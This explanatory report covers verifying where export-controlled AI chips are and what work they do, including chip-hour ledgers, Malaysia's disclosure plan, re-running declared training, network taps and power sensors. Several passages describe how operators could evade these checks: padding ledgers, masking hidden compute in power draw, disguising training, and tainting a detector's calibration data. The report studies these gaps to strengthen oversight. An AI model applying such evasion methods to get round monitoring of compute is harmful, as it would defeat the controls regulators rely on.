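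Nvidia has also said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act explicitly forbids these. That overstates the wording. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that seriously weakens a chip's cybersecurity, but it doesn't prohibit a company from building one either. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster also plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would come much closer to the kill switch Nvidia opposes.

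Even a simple location check adds software that answers messages from outside, and a flaw in that software could affect every chip that runs it. That risk is a good reason to let independent experts examine the code before Commerce requires it. Data centres that are disconnected from the internet for security reasons couldn't answer the messages, but they could use on-site audits.

Privacy critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan to gain access to encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress answered that a delay-based check reveals nothing about what the customer is doing and doesn't give the chip's exact location. He is right about the signal, but a register would be more sensitive because it would list the owners and sites of very valuable equipment, which could tell a spy or thief a lot. BIS would need to protect the register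 and could give inspectors only the entries they had to check.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two methods it considered best and found delay-based checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. It concluded that the most effective approach would probably combine delay-based checks with a small number of inspections. This makes sense because the remote check can cover every connected chip, while inspectors can concentrate on chips that don't respond or respond slowly. Avellar recommends a similar combination.

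Companies also worry that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips to avoid American tracking. But if Washington is more confident that chips will stay where they are, it may allow more sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling. The June text asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls for chips with these mechanisms. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other export powers had not solved the problem. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

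Whether the costs are worthwhile depends partly on how much smuggling there is. In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae. Estimates of the total are much higher than the known cases, but very uncertain. CNAS estimated that about 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million. A register with random checks would help settle this disagreement by measuring how many chips were missing without relying on the few smugglers who get caught.

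### A moved chip and a remote user

The table shows what officials could learn about a registered server in Malaysia if its owner told them nothing.

| What happens | Random inspection | Delay-based check |
|---|---|---|
| The server goes to China | The server is missing | A slow reply or none |
| The server waits in a warehouse | The inspector can open the crate | No reply |
| The owner secretly sells it in place | Everything looks correct | The usual reply |
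| A Chinese company rents it from abroad | Everything looks correct | The usual reply |

The delay depends on the distance between the landmark and the chip, not on how far away the user is. If a landmark near Osaka gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, whether a Japanese hospital or Tencent is using it. Measuring the distance to the user's computer wouldn't identify the user either, since a Chinese company's staff might work in Tokyo.

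Commerce's record of each chip's "current end-user" might not help with rented computing. If Commerce kept BIS's current definition, the entry for a chip in Osaka could correctly name the Japanese data-centre company and omit the company renting the chip. A wider definition would put the customer's name in the register, but the cloud company would supply it. The customer can also change within minutes, much faster than anyone would update a list of owners.

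For this reason, Avellar treats checking a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks. Know-your-customer checks can uncover a hidden parent company before a sale, but Avellar says they can't serve as continuous monitoring. Congress is also handling access separately from location. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the measures attached to the defence bill, includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act comes closest to addressing access in the study it orders before any rule. That study would look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the Act's requirement for exporters mentions only diversion.

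## Checking declared use of computing time

A delay-based check can show that a server is still near Kuala Lumpur, but not how many hours it ran, what it was used for or who the customer was. The cloud company has to declare those things. Officials can begin to test the declaration by adding up the declared chip-hours, because a site has a fixed number of them in a month and the company has to account for them all.

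### One month at a site with 10,000 chips

A hypothetical data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month they provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours, so the entries in the operator's ledger have to add up to that figure.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Sold to a reseller in Singapore | 2.0 |
| Sold to other customers | 3.1 |
| Operator's own use | 0.6 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 0.3 |
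| Idle | 1.2 |
| Total | 7.2 |

The operator's ledger balances. The reseller bought 2.0 million chip-hours and has to say who received them. It names an Indonesian software company (0.9 million), a Thai university (0.5 million) and a games studio (0.3 million). These add up to 1.7 million, so 0.3 million chip-hours are unexplained.

Avellar gives a formula for converting such a gap into an amount of computing:

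operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that real work achieves, assumed here to be 40%. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is its TPP of 15,832 divided by 16. The missing 0.3 million chip-hours are 1.08 billion chip-seconds, so they could have provided

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 1.08 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

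Whether this gap is large depends on the rule. The 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a gap of this size every month would take almost 20 years to reach that figure. But the US rule of November 2026 counts chips in use at the same time. The missing hours could come from 417 chips running all month, which is below the threshold of 758, or from 1,000 chips running for twelve and a half days, which is above it. The ledger therefore needs dates and numbers of chips as well as a monthly total.

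The reseller may have an innocent explanation, such as machines it rented but could not resell. It could also hide the gap by adding 0.3 million chip-hours to the Thai university's entry. Both ledgers would then balance, so an auditor would have to ask the university for its invoice, just as an auditor has to check both sides of a biofuel trader's sale. If the reseller instead assigned the hours to a front company, that company would confirm the false figure.

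### Hours that nobody used

Computing time can't be stored, so the reseller cannot carry 0.3 million unused chip-hours into the next month the way a biofuel trader may carry over fuel left in a tank. If the month was June, running the site's chips 24 hours a day in July provides only July's own 7.44 million chip-hours, so the site cannot also deliver the unused hours from June.

A cloud contract may let a customer use prepaid hours in a later month, but those hours are a promise of future service. If the customer uses 50,000 of June's hours in July, the machines do the work in July, and the ledger should show it under July.

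If a regulator let unused hours carry over, cheating would be easy. The reseller could sell 0.3 million chip-hours to an undeclared customer in June, report them as unused, and assign them on paper to the university in July. Even without a carry-over, work can easily be hidden by reporting it as idle time. The operator's 1.2 million idle chip-hours are four times the reseller's gap, so a regulator needs evidence that those machines were idle.

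### Records to set beside the ledger

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data, including chip-hours, power draw and network use, for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The records differ mainly in who controls them. In the table, "scheduler" means the software that assigns jobs to chips.

| Record | Who controls it | What it measures | How it could mislead |
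|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Electricity company, at the main meter | Energy precisely, chip-hours only roughly | Cooling shares the meter, and some work uses more power |
| Billing and payments | Cloud company, and the bank for payments | Hours sold and money received, exactly | Customers may leave paid hours unused, and the payer may be a reseller |
| Network traffic | Cloud company inside the site, telecoms company outside | Amount of data and network addresses | Encryption hides the contents, and an address may belong to a relay |
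| Scheduler logs | Cloud company, or a customer that rents whole machines | Start and end of each job, usually to the second | Whoever keeps the log can edit it |
| Chip counters | Whoever runs the server's software | Power, temperature and activity, several times a second | The software can report false values |

The chip counters give the most detail, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent the counters' readings or replay old ones from permitted work. The electricity company does not control what the chips do and has no reason to lie for the operator, but its meter gives only one figure for the whole site.

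Suppose a busy chip, with its share of the server, uses 1 kilowatt and an idle one 0.4, while chips under repair use nothing. The 5.7 million busy chip-hours and 1.2 million idle ones in the ledger above would then use 6,180 megawatt-hours (MWh) before cooling. If the operator secretly used all the idle time, consumption would rise by 12% to 6,900 MWh, which an investigator would probably notice.

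The reseller's gap is much harder to detect. If those 0.3 million chip-hours had been idle, the site would have used 180 MWh less, a difference of 3%. A 5% error in the estimate for busy chips would change the total by 285 MWh, which is more than the gap. Separate meters on the reseller's racks would make the gap easier to detect, because 180 MWh would be about 10% of what those racks use.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

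Malaysia wants to collect electricity figures along with data on chip imports. The planned law would require companies building data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the aim was to ensure that restricted chips were for domestic use, not re-export.

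The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains why the electricity figure can't give an exact number of chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, so 10 megawatts of chip power could mean about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. Actual power use varies with the work, other equipment also uses electricity, and chips may sit uninstalled for a long time. Johari has not said whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

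The government also plans to charge data centres for all the electricity capacity they reserve. A company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for 100. The charge is meant to free up capacity for others, but it would also raise the cost of reserving power for chips that had already left the country.

Under the plan, operators would have to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). But the electricity meter measures every machine in the building. An operator could therefore send half its Nvidia chips abroad, replace them with uncontrolled Chinese ones, and report power use that still matches its original imports. Requiring operators to declare all AI chips would close this gap with little extra burden.

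The plan could eventually help identify the data centres' users. Johari said his ministry did not yet have details of the centres' customers in China and would collect them on an ongoing basis. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers, and may not know who the users are. The Digital Ministry expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027, so the disclosures will probably come too late for the US rule's February deadline for existing customers.

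### Re-running part of the declared work

The most detailed proposals for checking what chips do come from research on possible international agreements, where a government might help the inspected company cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version of the ledger called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, a verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

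This check works best when a violation needs a lot of computing. At the assumed 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million H100 chip-hours, or almost ten months of the whole site's capacity, so it could not be hidden in the reseller's 0.3 million chip-hours. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several smaller data centres could train one model together, so a verifier would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

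Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking that declared work is what the company says it is and checking that the chips did nothing else. For the declared work, they build on an idea that Yonadav Shavit applied to AI rules in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* The verifier repeats a small part of the training:

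1. During training, the company saves snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also keeps the code and data for each interval between snapshots.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the snapshot from the start of an interval and repeats the declared work.
4. The verifier compares the result with the next snapshot. The two should be very close, though small differences in rounding may keep them from being identical.

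Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the company invented 50 of them. If the verifier repeats 60 randomly chosen intervals, the chance of including at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This takes 6% of the original computing.

A company might still be able to construct snapshots that pass the comparison without doing the training, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. A company could also do the training but overstate how many chips it needed. For example, it could declare that a run kept 1,000 chips busy for a month when 800 were enough, and use the other 200 for another customer. Every snapshot would be genuine, so the verifier also has to estimate how fast the declared work should run and treat unexplained slowness as a warning sign.

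For a finished model that answers users' questions, the verifier would rerun a sample of the questions and compare the new answers with the originals. The company would have to store the questions, which may contain private information, and the calculations would have to be repeatable enough for the answers to be compared.

### Network taps and signed records

Network taps, which are devices on the cables between servers, could show whether the chips also did undeclared work. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, and a trusted computer checks whether the sample fits the declared jobs. Training one model on many servers requires them to exchange large updates constantly, while servers running separate copies of a finished model send each other much less data. A burst of updates between servers declared to be only running finished models would therefore be suspicious.

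Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a very slow connection to the outside, which could carry text but not the updates that large-scale training needs. Their proposal requires physical access to the site but no access to the customer's code.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would tap a cluster's traffic and record it for later checking. The design is schematic, and Baker and colleagues still list the main analytical step as an open problem. Nobody has shown how to prove from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

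The chips could also keep the records themselves. Baker and colleagues describe a system that starts with secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software records which code and data produced a model, or which model produced a piece of text, and signs the record with the chip's secret key to create what they call a workload certificate. To account for all of a chip's time, the software would also have to stop the operator from deleting certificates or running jobs without them.

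Of all these methods, signed records could give the clearest view of the work, but only if nobody can break the chip's security, which is doubtful at present. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but others are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are easier to replace, which is a good reason to develop them even if they show less.

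### How much work can a power meter rule out?

A dishonest operator can change how much energy the declared work uses, so the electricity check is weaker than the site example suggests. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip. They ran matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI, with 60 combinations of number format, data and place in memory. The operation that used the most energy used about 25 times as much as the one that used the least. Even within the 16-bit format, energy use varied by a factor of two.

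An operator can exploit this variation in energy use by running the declared work on data that need little energy, such as zeros, and using the energy saved for hidden work. In a demonstration, runs with hidden work equal to as much as 41% of the machine's capacity used the same total energy as honest runs. In theory, the worst case is 116%, which is above 100% because the calculation measures capacity in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and can run twice as fast.

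If the verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, the share of hidden work it can't rule out falls to 34%. That share falls to 7.1% if the hidden work must also resemble the language-model calculations that the researchers tested, and a better estimate of the chip's background power lowers it further to 5.9%. But no available method lets an outsider confirm the clock speed, and without it the share stays near 100%.

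The researchers got these results from individual chips, using the chips' own energy counters. If the best case, 5.9%, held for the site in the ledger, it would amount to about 425,000 chip-hours of the site's capacity, more than the 300,000 that the reseller can't explain. An energy total might therefore limit how much a large secret project could do, but it would not settle a dispute over this gap.

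### Can a sensor recognise training?

A chip's power use over time can show what kind of work it is doing. Training repeats a cycle many times: the chip runs data through the model, calculates how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update especially recognisable because power use briefly drops while the chip mostly moves data.

Researchers clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. They then tested whether a program could sort the traces into training, text generation and non-AI work. They made another 680 recordings in which the operator tried to disguise training. The hardest disguise to detect mixed brief updates to a small set of extra weights into long stretches of text generation. Hiding training was possible, but the disguises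 slowed it by 28% to 69%.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own counters instead of an outside sensor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a program recordings of only permitted work on an H200, so that it would flag anything else, including types of cheating it had never seen.

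In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power data to look for the training cycle, which repeats about once a second, at the meter of a whole data centre.

| Experiment | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current sensor | 97% accuracy on new models | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with a rule that looks for the power drop |
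| Kimpson, current sensor | All 188 hidden training episodes detected, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second periods flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

An error rate that looks small in a laboratory can produce many false alarms at a data centre. If every chip in the ledger produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site's 7.2 million chip-hours in a month would produce about 820,000. A single false alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably. A verifier could also ignore isolated alarms and look for hundreds of chips that raise one at the same time, but nobody has shown how well this works, since Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip.

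Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method. The verifier first has to record the permitted work, and the operator controls the chip during the recording. The program used about 28 minutes of these recordings to decide how unusual a signal had to be to raise an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings made the program miss one type of hidden training completely. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem. Regularly testing the program with training that closely resembles the suspected hidden training could expose the failure.

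Kimpson's alarm detects work that differs from the declaration, whether or not that work is training. This could suit a data centre that runs one declared model all year, because any other work would be a violation. It is harder to use in a public cloud, which has hundreds of customers whose jobs change every day, because nobody could record all of those jobs in advance. Gargiulo and Kulp's method, which detects training, is more practical there. But the US rule allows Chinese customers to train models below the threshold, so an alarm for training would not by itself show that anyone had broken the rule.

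### Who used the hours

The methods answer different questions, and only a few of them help to identify the user.

| Method | How much? | For what? | By whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Roughly | Perhaps whether a large training run took place | No |
| Scheduler logs and bills | Yes, if accurate | Only what the job description says | An account or payer |
| Re-running declared work | Confirms the declared part | Yes, for the declared part | No |
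| Network taps | Partly | Often | At most a network address |
| Current sensor on a chip | Weakly | Training or other work | No |
| Signed workload records | Yes, if every chip keeps them | Yes | No, unless they include a verified identity |
| Contracts, ownership and payment records | Hours bought | Only the stated purpose | Yes, if the customer is genuine |

Physical measurements can't show who ordered a computation, because a company's ownership makes no difference to how a chip calculates. If a Thai university and a Hangzhou company each trained the same public model with the same code and data, the snapshots, the power pattern and the traffic between the servers could all be the same. A signed record might show that account 5521 ordered the work, but somebody would still have to know who opened the account.

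The customer's name therefore has to come from customer checks, and the ledger has to link it to the computing hours. Avellar proposes audits in which cloud companies link allocation logs and bills to a unique identifier for each customer, calculate the operations used, and compare the total with all the hours billed. The companies would report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar would limit these audits to large customers in high-risk countries, and suggests that cloud companies share information so that a customer can't avoid detection by splitting its work among them.

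A single identifier for the reseller in the ledger would be useless, because all 2.0 million chip-hours would carry the reseller's name. The data centre could instead require a separate account for each of the reseller's customers. Its own logs would then show 0.9 million chip-hours for the software company, 0.5 million for the university and 0.3 million for the games studio. If the remaining hours appeared under a fourth account, the auditor could ask for that customer's contract, ownership and payments. If they appeared under no account and the machines drew little power, the reseller's claim that the hours went unused would be believable.

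Separate accounts cannot stop the games studio from letting another company use its login. But if the studio suddenly buys ten times its usual hours, or its workload changes from rendering images to training a language model, the auditor has reason to look more closely. Such technical evidence can show that the declared customer is unlikely to be the actual user, even though it doesn't identify who is.

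### Confidential work

AI companies have good reasons to object to inspections. A copy of a model's weights may be worth more than the computers it runs on, and the training data can include customers' private information. Re-running part of a training job would put both on a machine outside the company's control.

Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters for this purpose. The verifier supplies and secures the computers, so it knows the test is genuine. The inspected company controls what leaves the building, which may be only the word "pass" or "fail". Another option is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets an approved program process encrypted data without revealing the data to either side. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. The pilot covered safety tests of a model, so it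 shows that two parties can share a test this way, but not that the method would withstand a hostile government. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Sensors can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models. Baker and colleagues want taps and sensors to have simple, open designs that both sides can inspect, and no internet connection. Taking readings less often might also help, since Gargiulo and Kulp's program worked almost as well with only one reading in 256. A verifier could set the sensor to record only the detail needed to recognise training.

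Customers' names are easier to protect than model weights, because an official can check them without access to a model or its data. Tan recommends that Malaysia create a secure, confidential reporting system so that authorities can identify the data centres affected by the US rule without exposing their business. Such a system would be much easier to build than a trusted cluster.

Baker and colleagues also warn that inspections could give governments too much power over AI, and they limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That would exempt most businesses and researchers, but also a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a few weeks. Under the US rule, that rental is enough to require a licence if the company's ultimate parent is in China.
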